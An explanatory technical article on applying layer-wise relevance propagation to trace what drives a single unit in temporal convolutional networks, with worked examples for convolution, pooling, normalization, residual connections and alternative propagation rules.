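# Layer-wise relevance propagation for tracing what drives a unit in a temporal convolutional network

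## What is being traced, and through what kind of network?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining what a neural network computed from one particular input. It takes a number the network produced, such as the score for "this patient will develop sepsis", and divides it into shares, one for each input value. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers, where the shares form a heatmap over the pixels. Other researchers have since applied it to networks that process time series, where the heatmap covers data such as hours of blood-pressure readings or the track of a moving hand. LRP usually starts from the network's final output, but it can also start from one internal unit, and the heatmap then shows which parts of the input drove that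 unit.

Tracing what drives a single unit on a single input overlaps with two established lines of work. In *Sequential Interpretability*, a review of methods for networks that process sequences, Shickel and Rashidi (2020) distinguish studying what a network's units respond to from finding the time steps behind one prediction. They also warn that one unit may mean little by itself, because groups of units carry the recognizable content in the higher layers.

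### Time series, filters and units

A time series is a list of numbers in time order. With several sensors, the data form a grid with time along one side and sensors along the other. In *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes*, Cho, Chang and colleagues (2020) used smartphone recordings of human activity with 128 time steps and 9 sensors, and a gesture dataset with 945 steps and one sensor. In *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020) built a hospital early-warning network whose input is 24 hourly steps of 33 clinical measurements, such as pulse and blood lactate.

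Neural networks process such a grid in layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies some numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on a result called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit a set of known examples.

In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its inputs from a short stretch of time, and all positions share one set of weights, called the filter. Computing the layer means sliding the filter along the series. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for time series classification*, give the example of a filter of length 3 whose weights are all one third, which turns a series into its moving average. With the weights −1, 0 and 1, the same operation gives large values wherever the series is rising. The designer chooses the filter's length, and training finds the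 weights. With several sensors, the filter spans all of them at once and slides along time only, so a filter of length 7 over 9 sensors has 63 weights.

Each filter produces a new series, with one number for each position where it stopped. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 series, which the next layer processes much as the first layer processed the sensor data. A channel is the whole series from one filter, which acts as a pattern detector applied at every position. A unit is one time position in that series, so an explanation of a unit concerns one stretch of one recording. Cho and colleagues call this single position a "node" and point out that "unit" is used in some earlier work for the entire channel.

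After the weighted sum, the networks of both Cho and Lauritsen apply a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is not a unit in the sense above. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A unit's activation after the ReLU is therefore either zero or positive, and when it is zero, there is no activation to divide.

### Two designs under one name

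Filters are short, but the patterns that matter in a time series can be long. Designers have two main ways to handle this, and the term "temporal convolutional network" has been used for both.

One is pooling, which moves a window along each channel and replaces the numbers inside it with a single number, which is the largest in max pooling and the mean in average pooling. The stride is the distance the window moves each time. A window of 8 with a stride of 8 leaves a series one eighth as long, so the next filter covers eight times as much of the original recording with the same number of weights. Global pooling reduces the whole channel to one number. The main network of Cho and colleagues has three convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer, and then a fully connected layer, whose units take in every output of the previous layer.

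The other way is dilation, which spreads the weights of a filter apart. An ordinary filter of length 3 combines three neighboring steps. With a dilation of 4 it combines steps $t$, $t-4$ and $t-8$. For a filter $f$ of length $k$ and a dilation $d$, the weighted sum at time $t$ is

$$F(t)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(i)\,x_{t-d\cdot i}$$

As written, this convolution is also causal, since it uses only present and past steps. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018) define a temporal convolutional network as causal, with an output as long as its input. Padding the start of the series with zeros keeps every layer at full length. Their version doubles the dilation at each level and has residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output.

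This strict sense of the term is narrower than the original. In *Temporal Convolutional Networks for Action Segmentation and Detection*, Lea, Flynn and colleagues (2016) used it for both a network with max pooling and a dilated network adapted from WaveNet, a speech synthesis model. They ran causal and acausal versions of each. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this earlier use and presented the term as a description of a family of designs. Cho and colleagues use the term "temporal CNNs", and their pooled network is a temporal convolutional network only in the broad sense.

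Pooling loses timing information. *Skeleton-Based Action Segmentation with Multi-Stage Spatial-Temporal Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes pooling as gaining long range but losing fine-grained information, and *MS-TCN* (2019), a network that labels every frame of a video, omits pooling because it lowers temporal resolution. The loss also affects tracing, because max pooling passes on the largest of eight numbers and drops its position, so anyone working backward from a later layer has to recover that position from the stored activations. A dilated network that keeps the full sequence length still has one unit per channel for every time step in every layer.

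Lauritsen and colleagues' clinical network is a temporal convolutional network in the strict sense. It has three blocks of causal dilated convolutions with 64 filters each, and no pooling between them. At the end, a global average over time reduces each channel to one number for the final prediction.

### How the receptive field grows

The receptive field of a unit is the stretch of input that can affect it. In the first layer this is just the filter length. Further up it depends on every layer in between, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a closed formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

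$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)$$

Here $k_l$ is the window length of layer $l$, whether filter or pool, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. Each layer extends the receptive field by its window length minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of the layers below it. If those strides are all 1, the layer adds $k_l - 1$ input steps. After a pooling layer with a stride of 8, each additional position in a later layer's window adds 8 input steps.

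The gesture network of Cho and colleagues has filters of length 15, 11 and 7 and pools of size 8, 8 and 4. They do not state the strides. If each pool's stride equals its size, which is the common default in software, the field grows like this:

| Layer | Window length | Input steps between neighboring units | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Pooling 1 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
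| Convolution 2 | 11 | 8 | 102 |
| Pooling 2 | 8 | 64 | 158 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 64 | 542 |
| Pooling 3 | 4 | 256 | 734 |

A unit in the second convolutional layer can draw on 102 of the 945 time steps, about a ninth of the recording, and a unit in the third can draw on 542, more than half. These figures depend heavily on the assumed strides. With a stride of 1 throughout, a third-layer unit could draw on only 45 steps. The fields of two adjacent second-layer units start 8 steps apart, so they share 94 of their 102 time steps.

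Cho and colleagues also trained a residual network on the same kind of data, and they do report the receptive field lengths for its nine layers: 15, 25, 31, 45, 55, 61, 75, 85 and 91. These match the formula for filter lengths of 15, 11 and 7, repeated three times, with a stride of 1 throughout. The nine layers without pooling therefore cover less of the input than two layers with a pool between them.

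R Documentation's *UWaveGestureLibrary* lists the gesture recordings as 315 time points on each of three axes of motion. Since 945 is three times 315, the single series of 945 points is evidently the three axes laid end to end. The receptive fields of most second-layer units stay within one axis. A field of 542 steps always crosses from one axis into another, so two points far apart in it may belong to the same instant of the gesture.

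Dilation lets a unit cover more time steps with the same number of layers. With filters of length 3 and dilations of 1, 2 and 4, three layers cover 15 steps, against 7 without dilation, and each further layer that doubles the dilation roughly doubles the total. The clinical network has filters of length 4 and two convolutions per block, and the dilation grows in only one of the two. Lauritsen and colleagues put its maximum receptive field at 31 steps. Six undilated layers with filters of the same length would cover 19 steps, too few for the 24-hour window, so a unit at the last hour needs dilation to cover the whole day. The network is causal, so a unit at the tenth hour still depends only on the first ten hours.

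### From what could affect a unit to what did

This arithmetic depends only on the architecture, so it is the same for every patient and every gesture. The steps inside a receptive field also don't count equally. Three layers of length-3 filters, with all weights equal to 1 and no ReLU, have a receptive field of seven steps. The middle step reaches the top unit by seven different routes and the two outermost steps by one route each, so a small change in the middle step moves the unit seven times as much. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this influence tends toward a bell curve in deep stacks. The region of real influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Their theory relies on simplified networks and averages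 over many inputs. For any single input, a ReLU can block a route entirely, because a unit whose summed input is well below zero still outputs zero when its inputs change a little.

Attribution measures how much each input value contributed to a particular output. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, which is the effect a small change in that value would have. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis marks patches of empty street, because adding something like a motorbike there would raise the "scooter" score. An attribution should mark the scooter, because its purpose is to explain why the score has its actual value rather than zero.

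A unit with three inputs shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Suppose the input values are 3, 0 and 2, and the weights are 1, 5 and −0.5. Multiplying each value by its weight gives contributions of 3, 0 and −1, which add up to an activation of 2. The unit is most sensitive to the second input, which has the largest weight, but that input contributed nothing this time because its value was zero.

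Relevance is the LRP term for these contributions. For a classifier's output, Bach and colleagues interpret positive relevance as evidence that the thing to be detected is present, and negative relevance as evidence against it. For an internal unit, positive relevance marks input values that raised the activation, and negative relevance marks values that lowered it. An abnormal reading that matters a great deal to a doctor can still have no relevance to the unit under study.

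In the example, the shares 3, 0 and −1 add up to the activation of 2. LRP extends this to the whole network through conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the number at the start. Bach and colleagues enforce conservation locally, at each unit. The chosen unit starts with its own activation as its relevance and divides that among the units that feed it. Each of those adds up the shares it receives from above and divides the sum in turn, until the shares reach the input. Relevance travels only along connections, so a map for a second-layer gesture unit is blank outside its 102 steps, and in a causal network no relevance can reach an hour later than the unit's own.

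Conservation ties the map to the activation, but it is a weak guarantee. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately poor rule that divides the total according to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. For the three inputs above, the rule gives 1.5, 0 and 0.5. These scores also add up to 2, but the third is positive even though that input lowered the activation. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, require only approximate conservation, because a bias adds to the activation without belonging to any input. They also note that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, and noted that different procedures with different results may satisfy them.

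## How does relevance pass back through convolution and pooling?

LRP first runs the network forward on one recording and stores every activation. It then works backward from the chosen unit, one layer at a time, using a rule for each type of layer to divide relevance among the layer's inputs. Most layer types use the same proportional rule with different weights. Max pooling is the main exception, and it makes the finished map harder to read.

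The whole calculation can be worked by hand for a small network whose input is five time steps from one sensor, with the values 1, 3, 2, 0 and 1. A filter with weights −1 and 2 slides along the input, computing twice the later value minus the earlier one at each position. The four results are 5, 1, −2 and 2, and the ReLU changes the −2 to 0. Max pooling in pairs keeps the 5 from the first pair and the 2 from the second. The final unit multiplies these by 1 and −1 and adds them, which gives an activation of 3. No layer has a bias. LRP has to divide the 3 among the five input values.

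### The basic rule

In a dense (fully connected) layer, let $a_j$ be the activation of lower unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ the weight between it and upper unit $k$, $b_k$ the bias of the upper unit and $R_k$ its relevance. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues, which later papers call LRP-0, is

$$z_k=\sum_j a_j w_{jk}+b_k,\qquad R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k$$

The fraction is the part of $z_k$ that came from unit $j$, and the sum collects the shares from all the upper units.

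At the final unit of the small network, the two contributions are 5 and −2, and both $z$ and the relevance are 3. The relevance divided by $z$ is 1, so the shares are also 5 and −2. This happens at the start of every LRP pass because the explained unit's relevance is its own activation. In lower layers, relevance and activation usually differ. A unit may have an activation of 4 but a relevance of only 0.5 because its connections to the units above have small weights, and the rule then divides the 0.5 among the unit's inputs.

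Without a bias, the fractions add up to 1, but a single fraction can be far larger than 1. If two contributions are 3 and −2.9, then $z$ is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 30 and −29. Bach and colleagues noted that the shares can grow without limit as $z$ approaches zero. They added a small stabilizing term to the denominator to prevent this, but some relevance is lost as a result.

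Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. Bach and colleagues observed that once a unit's relevance is fixed, its activation function does not affect how that relevance is divided, since the proportions depend only on the terms of the weighted sum. The ReLU still matters indirectly, because a unit that it set to zero contributed nothing to the layer above and so receives no relevance to pass on.

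Biases make conservation only approximate. The total that unit $k$ passes down is

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k}=R_k\left(1-\frac{b_k}{z_k}\right)$$

where $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ is the share going from $k$ to $j$. If the final unit of the small network had a bias of 1, its activation would be 4. The shares would still be 5 and −2, so the map would add up to 3, and the bias would have absorbed the remaining 1. With a bias of −1 the activation would be 2 and the map would again add up to 3, which is more than the number it explains.

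Researchers handle the bias in several ways. Samek and colleagues treat it as an extra input with a constant value of 1, which keeps its own share of the relevance. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, applied LRP to a network that slides filters along the words of newsgroup posts, much as a temporal network slides them along sensor readings. They divided each bias equally among the inputs under the filter. This restores the total relevance but also assigns some to inputs whose value is zero. In a causal network, some would go to the zeros that pad the series before the recording begins. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, advise designers to keep biases at zero or below during training. Their sample code for a rule restricted to positive weights sets the biases to zero before dividing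 the relevance.

### Pooling

Average pooling is a linear layer in which each of the $N$ pooled values has the weight $1/N$. LRP-0 therefore applies directly, and each position receives relevance in proportion to its activation. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives the same rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. If the small network averaged the activations at its four positions (5, 1, 0 and 2), the result would be 2, and LRP-0 would split a relevance of 2 into 1.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5.

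Global average pooling works the same way over a whole channel. In the clinical network of Lauritsen and colleagues, LRP-0 would divide the relevance of each of the 64 channel averages among the 24 hours, in proportion to that channel's activation at each hour.

For max pooling, the usual rule gives all the relevance to the position with the largest activation. In the small network, the first pool passes its 5 to position 1 and the second passes its −2 to position 4. Positions 2 and 3 get nothing. Bach and colleagues reached this rule by way of a family of averages that raise each activation to a power $p$ before adding, for which the share of position $j$ is

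$$\frac{a_j^{\,p}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}^{\,p}}$$

With $p=1$, this is the rule for average pooling. If a pool holds 5 and 1, the larger value receives 83% of the relevance with $p=1$, 96% with $p=2$, and more than 99.8% with $p=4$. As $p$ goes to infinity, the average approaches the maximum and the largest value's share approaches 100%.

Winner-take-all restores the timing that max pooling drops. In the first two pools of Cho and colleagues' gesture network, it returns each pooled value's relevance to one of eight positions. Global max pooling concentrates relevance further. Arras and colleagues' text classifier takes each channel's maximum over the whole document, so a filter of length 2 can pass relevance to at most two words, however long the document is.

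Montavon and colleagues divide a pool's relevance in proportion to the activations in it, even for max pooling, rather than using winner-take-all. In the preprint of their tutorial, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), they contrast this with Bach and colleagues' rule and give continuity as the reason, meaning that a small change in the input should not produce a very different map. In *Tutorial* (2016), a guide to programming LRP, Montavon replaces every max pooling layer with an average pooling layer during the backward pass. Under LRP-0, this gives the same shares as proportional division when the activations are non-negative.

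ROCKET, a time-series classifier, uses a less common kind of pooling. Its filters have fixed random weights, and only the classifier on top of them is trained. ROCKET reduces each filter's output to two numbers, the maximum and the proportion of positive values. *ROCKET-LRP* (Ling, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) computes how much each number mattered to the classifier and passes that relevance back to the recording. Relevance from the maximum follows the winner-take-all rule. For the proportion of positive values, the method divides the relevance equally among all positions with a positive output. The two amounts are then added at each position.

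The equal division makes sense because every positive position adds the same amount to the count, whether its output is 0.01 or 100. It also works where derivatives are useless, since a small change in the input usually leaves the count unchanged. But it can produce odd results one layer further down. The small network's filter outputs before the ReLU are 5, 1, −2 and 2, so the proportion of positive values is 0.75, and positions 1, 2 and 4 receive 0.25 each. Position 2's output of 1 is the sum of −3 and 4, so LRP-0 splits its 0.25 into −0.75 and 1. That 1 is the largest score in the resulting map, but it belongs to the third time step, which did not contribute to the filter's strongest response.

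### Convolution

A convolutional layer is a dense layer with most of its weights missing and the rest repeated, so LRP-0 carries over. Only the bookkeeping changes. Take a filter of length $m$ with dilation $d$, and let $w_{k,c,i}$ be the weight that filter $k$ gives to input channel or sensor $c$ at a distance of $i$ places back. The forward pass and the division are then

$$z_{k,t}=b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} w_{k,c,i}\;a_{c,\,t-d\cdot i}$$

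$$R_{c,s}=\sum_{k}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{w_{k,c,i}\;a_{c,s}}{z_{k,\,s+d\cdot i}}\;R_{k,\,s+d\cdot i}$$

On the forward pass, the output at position $t$ depends on input steps at and before $t$. On the backward pass, input step $s$ receives relevance from every filter in the layer, at each position where the filter covered $s$. These positions are at and after $s$. Ling and colleagues use the same formula for ROCKET, but they leave the bias out of the denominator and add a stabilizing term.

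In the small network, position 1 covers steps 1 and 2. Their contributions are −1 and 6, its output is 5 and its relevance is 5, so the shares are −1 and 6. Position 4 covers steps 4 and 5, with contributions of 0 and 2 and a relevance of −2, so the shares are 0 and −2. Positions 2 and 3 have no relevance to divide. Step 2 lies under positions 1 and 2, but only position 1 has anything to give it. The whole pass looks like this:

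| Layer | Values on the forward pass | Relevance on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Final unit | 3 | 3 |
| After max pooling | 5, 2 | 5, −2 |
| After convolution and ReLU | 5, 1, 0, 2 | 5, 0, 0, −2 |
| Input | 1, 3, 2, 0, 1 | −1, 6, 0, 0, −2 |

Each row of relevance adds up to 3. According to the map, the second time step drove the unit, the fifth held it back, and the first held it back slightly.

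In a real layer, each step receives many more shares of relevance. Each convolution in the clinical network has 64 filters of length 4, so one hour of one input channel can receive 256 shares. In a causal layer, the last hour receives only 64, because each filter covers it from only one position. This imbalance already exists on the forward pass, where the last hour feeds fewer units.

Dilation changes only which time steps receive relevance, because a filter passes none to the steps it skips. When dilations double from layer to layer, the less dilated layers below spread relevance to the time steps in between.

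When relevance reaches the input, each time step has one score per sensor. Arras and colleagues add up the scores of the 300 numbers that represent a word to get one score for the word. Adding over sensors in the same way gives one score per time step. The total relevance stays the same, but positive and negative scores can cancel. An hour in which pulse has a relevance of 4 and lactate has −4 gets a score of zero.

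### Four steps in code

A program that looped over all these shares one by one would be slow. Montavon and colleagues show how to do the work with two operations that every neural network library already has: the forward pass of a layer and the backward pass that libraries use to compute derivatives during training. For the convolution in the small network, the four steps are:

| Step | Operation | Result |
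|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward pass | Apply the filter to the inputs to get $z$ | 5, 1, −2, 2 |
| 2. Divide | $s = R / z$ at each position | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| 3. Backward pass | Send $s$ back through the filter to get $c$ | −1, 2, 0, 1, −2 |
| 4. Multiply | $R = a \cdot c$ at each time step | −1, 6, 0, 0, −2 |

For each time step, step 3 multiplies the $s$ of every position that covers it by the connecting weight and adds the results to get $c$. The fourth time step, for example, lies under positions 3 and 4, so its $c$ is (2 × 0) + (−1 × −1) = 1. Its input value is zero, so step 4 of the procedure gives it no relevance. Montavon's guide gives $c$ as the derivative of $\sum_k z_k s_k$ with respect to the inputs, with $s$ held constant, so a programmer needs no special code for strides, dilation or padding.

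Montavon and colleagues estimate that propagating relevance with their simplest rule takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, and that more elaborate rules take five to seven times as much. These totals include the forward pass. Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights, so relevance passes back through it in the same four steps.

### Checking the map by deletion

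LRP-0 measures each contribution against an input of zero, so the natural check is to set the value at one step to zero and run the network again. If the scores are right, the activation should fall by the relevance of that step, or rise if the relevance was negative.

| Step deleted | Relevance | Expected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 6 | −6 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
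| 4 (already zero) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | +2 | +2 |

The map is exact for every time step except the second, which has the largest score. Deleting the second value lowers the unit by 1, from 3 to 2, which is 5 less than its score. The output of position 1 would fall by 6, from 5 to −1, but the ReLU stops it at 0, which accounts for 1 of the difference. The pool then switches to position 2, whose output was 1, which accounts for another 1. The other 3 arises because the second time step contributed −3 to position 2, so deleting it raises that output from 1 to 4. The original map could not show this, because position 2 was not the maximum and so had no relevance to divide.

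Lowering the second value gradually reveals changes that a single deletion misses. The activation falls from 3 to 1/3 as the value drops to 5/3, where positions 1 and 2 tie. Below that point, pooling selects position 2, and the activation climbs again, reaching 2 when the value is zero. The relevance map changes abruptly at the tie, although the activation is practically the same on both sides. As the value drops past the tie, the second step's relevance goes from about 3.3 to about −1.7, and the third step's goes from zero to 4.

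Montavon and colleagues' continuity criterion addresses this kind of jump. They measure continuity as the largest change in the relevance scores relative to the change in the input. Their proportional rule removes the jump at the tie because two equal activations get equal shares. On the original input, it gives the map −0.83, 2.5, 3.33, 0 and −2. The second step's score is now closer to the effect of deleting it, but the third step has the highest score even though deleting it has no effect. Over all five steps, the errors against the deletion results add up to exactly 5 for both maps, so the proportional rule is no more accurate about single deletions on this example.

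The third step does matter once the second value is deleted, because the runner-up then depends on it. Deleting both lowers the final weighted sum from 3 to −2. The winner-take-all map gives the third step a score of zero because it did not contribute to the actual result, while the proportional map gives it credit for what it would contribute if the second value were gone.

A large positive score that came back through max pooling therefore identifies the step that supplied the largest value in the pooling window on this recording. How far the unit would fall without that step depends on the other values in the window, which the map omits. In time series, another value should often take over as the largest, because a pattern that excites a filter at one position often excites it at the next. In the gesture network's first layer, with filters of length 15, neighboring positions share 14 of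 their 15 time steps. Deleting one step therefore usually changes the largest value and the others together, sometimes in opposite directions. Showing that a step was necessary requires deleting it and measuring the change in the unit. Before dismissing a step with a score of zero, researchers should also try deleting it along with the step that supplied the largest value.

Average pooling reduces the problem but does not remove it. With average pooling in pairs, the small network's final unit has an activation of 2, and its LRP-0 map is −0.5, 1.5, 2, 0 and −1. Deleting the second value lowers the activation by 1, not the 1.5 in the map, and deleting the third lowers it by 0.5, not 2. These errors arise because the ReLU keeps outputs from falling below zero. They total 2, compared with 5 for the max pooling network. Montavon and colleagues recommend sum pooling over other kinds for networks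 meant to be explainable. Sum pooling divides relevance in the same way as average pooling.

They also suggest a remedy for networks that are already trained, which is to shift the input by a few places in each direction, compute a map for each shifted copy, realign the maps and average them. They tried this on images, to clean up noisy heatmaps and the artifacts of large strides. Pools in a temporal network also have fixed borders, so moving a recording by one step can change which positions compete with each other. Averaging over shifts should make a map less dependent on where the borders fall. Too many shifts introduce new errors, because the network then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

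### Batch normalization and residual connections

Two further kinds of layer are common in convolutional networks. Batch normalization rescales each channel to keep its values in a steady range during training. After training it is a fixed operation that subtracts a stored mean $\mu$, divides by a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$. Since that amounts to one multiplication and one addition, a programmer can merge it into the neighboring convolution before running LRP. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the formulas. When the normalization comes between the convolution and its ReLU, the merged weights and bias are

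$$w'=\frac{\gamma\,w}{\sigma},\qquad b'=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}$$

When the normalization layer comes after the ReLU, it merges into the next convolution instead. The merged convolution doesn't exactly match the original layers where the filter covers padding, because the network pads with zeros after normalizing, while the merged bias is calculated as if every position under the filter held a normalized value. In a causal network, this affects the start of the series.

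Merging normalization layers into convolutions has become routine. Samek and colleagues recommend it, and *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) uses it to reduce an image network to convolutions and max pooling before applying LRP. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) rewrites both batch normalization and average pooling as equivalent convolutions, so that one four-step procedure handles them all. The older practice, which goes back to Bach and colleagues, was to pass relevance through normalization layers unchanged.

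The two treatments can give quite different maps. Suppose position 1 of the small network, with its contributions of −1 and 6, passed through a normalization with a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. Its output would be 1 instead of 5. After merging, the contributions are −0.5 and 3 and the bias is −1.5, so a relevance of 1 becomes shares of −0.5 and 3. If LRP skips the normalization, the same relevance becomes −0.2 and 1.2. Both treatments give the same ratio between the two time steps, but merging changes how much this position counts relative to all the others, because it turns the stored mean into a bias that adds relevance.

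Guillemot and colleagues compared the treatments on handwritten digits and small photographs and found the merged maps more accurate for convolutional networks. For fully connected networks with batch normalization, neither treatment produced usable maps. They judged the heatmaps by eye and tested only images, so the result is weak evidence for preferring either treatment in a temporal network.

The addition in a residual connection is a linear layer with weights of 1, so LRP-0 splits the relevance in proportion to the two values being added. If the skip connection, which carries the block's input past the block, holds 4 and the block's output is −1, the sum is 3. A relevance of 3 then splits into 4 for the skip connection and −1 for the block. The block's share passes back through its convolutions, and the skip connection's share goes directly to the block's input.

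Some papers divide the relevance differently. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), on predicting how long equipment will last, splits it equally between the two branches at each addition. It calls this LRP-0, although LRP-0 would give an equal split only if the branches carried equal values. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compared an equal split with a division by the absolute size of the two values, which in the example gives 2.4 and 0.6. They preferred the division by size after tests on an image classifier, and they found that sending relevance through the skip connections improved the maps. Dividing by absolute size ignores the fact that the block lowered the sum, as does the deliberately poor rule that Bach and colleagues used as a warning. Otsuki and colleagues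 combine it with a rule that counts only positive weights, so their maps would show little negative evidence in any case. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports a related problem in a variant of LRP that uses relative scores, where artifacts appear in the map unless the two branches are on the same scale before their scores are added.

The way relevance is split between a skip connection and its residual block affects how sharply the map is focused in time. Relevance that takes the skip connection stays at the same time step, while relevance that goes through the block spreads over the steps its filters cover. If relevance is split equally at each of three consecutive blocks, one eighth of it passes through the skip connections alone and lands on the explained unit's own time step, regardless of what the recording contains.

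## How much does the choice of propagation rule change the map?

LRP-0 divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. Researchers also use several other propagation rules, mainly to get cleaner maps from deep networks. Even in the tiny five-step network of the previous section, whose final unit has an activation of 3, the relevance of the second time step ranges from 1.5 to 12 under the rules below. Depending on the rule, the first step appears to have raised the unit's activation or lowered it.

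### Rules for the hidden layers

LRP-ε adds Bach and colleagues' stabilizing term to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_k$, so that it always moves the denominator away from zero:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

Under LRP-ε, each unit passes on the fraction $|z_k|/(|z_k|+\varepsilon)$ of its relevance and absorbs the rest. A unit with a large sum loses little, while one whose contributions are weak or nearly cancel loses most of its relevance. With ε = 1, the earlier example of contributions of 3 and −2.9 gives shares of 2.7 and −2.6 instead of 30 and −29. The ratio between the shares of a unit's inputs stays the same, so LRP-ε only changes how much each unit counts relative to the others.

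The ε term makes some relevance disappear. With ε = 1 in the small network, the final unit passes on three quarters of its relevance, position 1 passes on five sixths and position 4 passes on two thirds. In total, 0.875 of the original relevance of 3 is lost. The effect of a given ε also depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and networks. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 for the part of a network that processes questions about images.

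LRP-γ gives positive weights extra influence. Leaving out the bias, and writing $w^+$ for a weight that is set to zero if negative, the rule is

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^{+})}\,R_k$$

With γ = 1, positive weights count double. The final unit's contributions of 5 and −2 become 10 and −2, and its relevance of 3 splits into 3.75 and −0.75. The total relevance stays the same, but the inhibitory part shrinks as γ grows. The fifth time step's relevance is −2 at γ = 0, −1.41 at γ = 0.25, −0.75 at γ = 1 and −0.11 at γ = 10. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) point out in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that a small γ only partly protects against tiny denominators. At γ = 0.25, contributions of 3 and −2.9 still get shares of 4.4 and −3.4.

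LRP-αβ divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^{+}}{\sum_{j'}(a_{j'} w_{j'k})^{+}}-\beta\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^{-}}{\sum_{j'}(a_{j'} w_{j'k})^{-}}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

The α2β1 version gives the positive contributions together 2 times the unit's relevance and the negative ones together −1 times it, however strong the inhibition was. A unit with contributions of 100 and −1 gets the same shares, 2 and −1, as one with contributions of 100 and −99.

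The scores can also grow from layer to layer. In the small network, α2β1 splits the 3 into 6 and −3 at the final unit, then splits the 6 at position 1 into −6 and 12. Binder and colleagues proved a limit on this growth that holds whatever the size of the weights. For α2β1, the positive scores can total at most 8 times the starting relevance after two layers and 128 times after four. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports a result consistent with this growth: α2β1 worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

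The αβ formula is also undefined at position 4, which has no negative contributions, because the β term there is zero divided by zero. A program that treats this term as zero will pass down −6 instead of −3, and the finished map will add up to 0 instead of 3.

The z+ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^{+}}{\sum_{j'}(a_{j'} w_{j'k})^{+}}\,R_k$$

The z+ rule has no parameter to tune, and LRP-γ approaches it as γ goes to infinity. If the explained activation is positive, no score in the map can be negative or larger than that activation. However, the rule discards all information about inhibition, which matters for filters that compare two moments. For example, a rise-detecting filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 has an output of 3 when readings go from 4 to 7. LRP-0 assigns −4 to the earlier reading and 7 to the later one. The z+ rule assigns 3 to the later reading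 and 0 to the earlier one, even though a rise depends on both.

### Rules for the input layer

LRP-γ is meant for inputs that are zero or positive. Activations after a ReLU meet this condition, but sensor readings often do not, because researchers commonly standardize them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023) standardized every electrode signal before training a network to recognize sleep stages.

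LRP-γ can assign relevance with the wrong sign when inputs are negative. Suppose a unit has inputs of −2 and −3 and weights of 1 and −1. The contributions are −2 and 3, and the activation is 1. With γ = 1, the rule doubles the positive weight, which changes the first contribution to −4 and the denominator to −1. The shares are then 4 and −3, both with the wrong sign. Binder and colleagues write the rule so that γ boosts positive contributions instead of positive weights, which gives shares of −0.5 and 1.5.

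LRP-0 gives no relevance to an input of zero, but the zero point is often arbitrary. The same temperature series would get different maps in Celsius and Fahrenheit, even from two networks built to give identical outputs. After standardization, zero is the average, so an average pulse never receives relevance.

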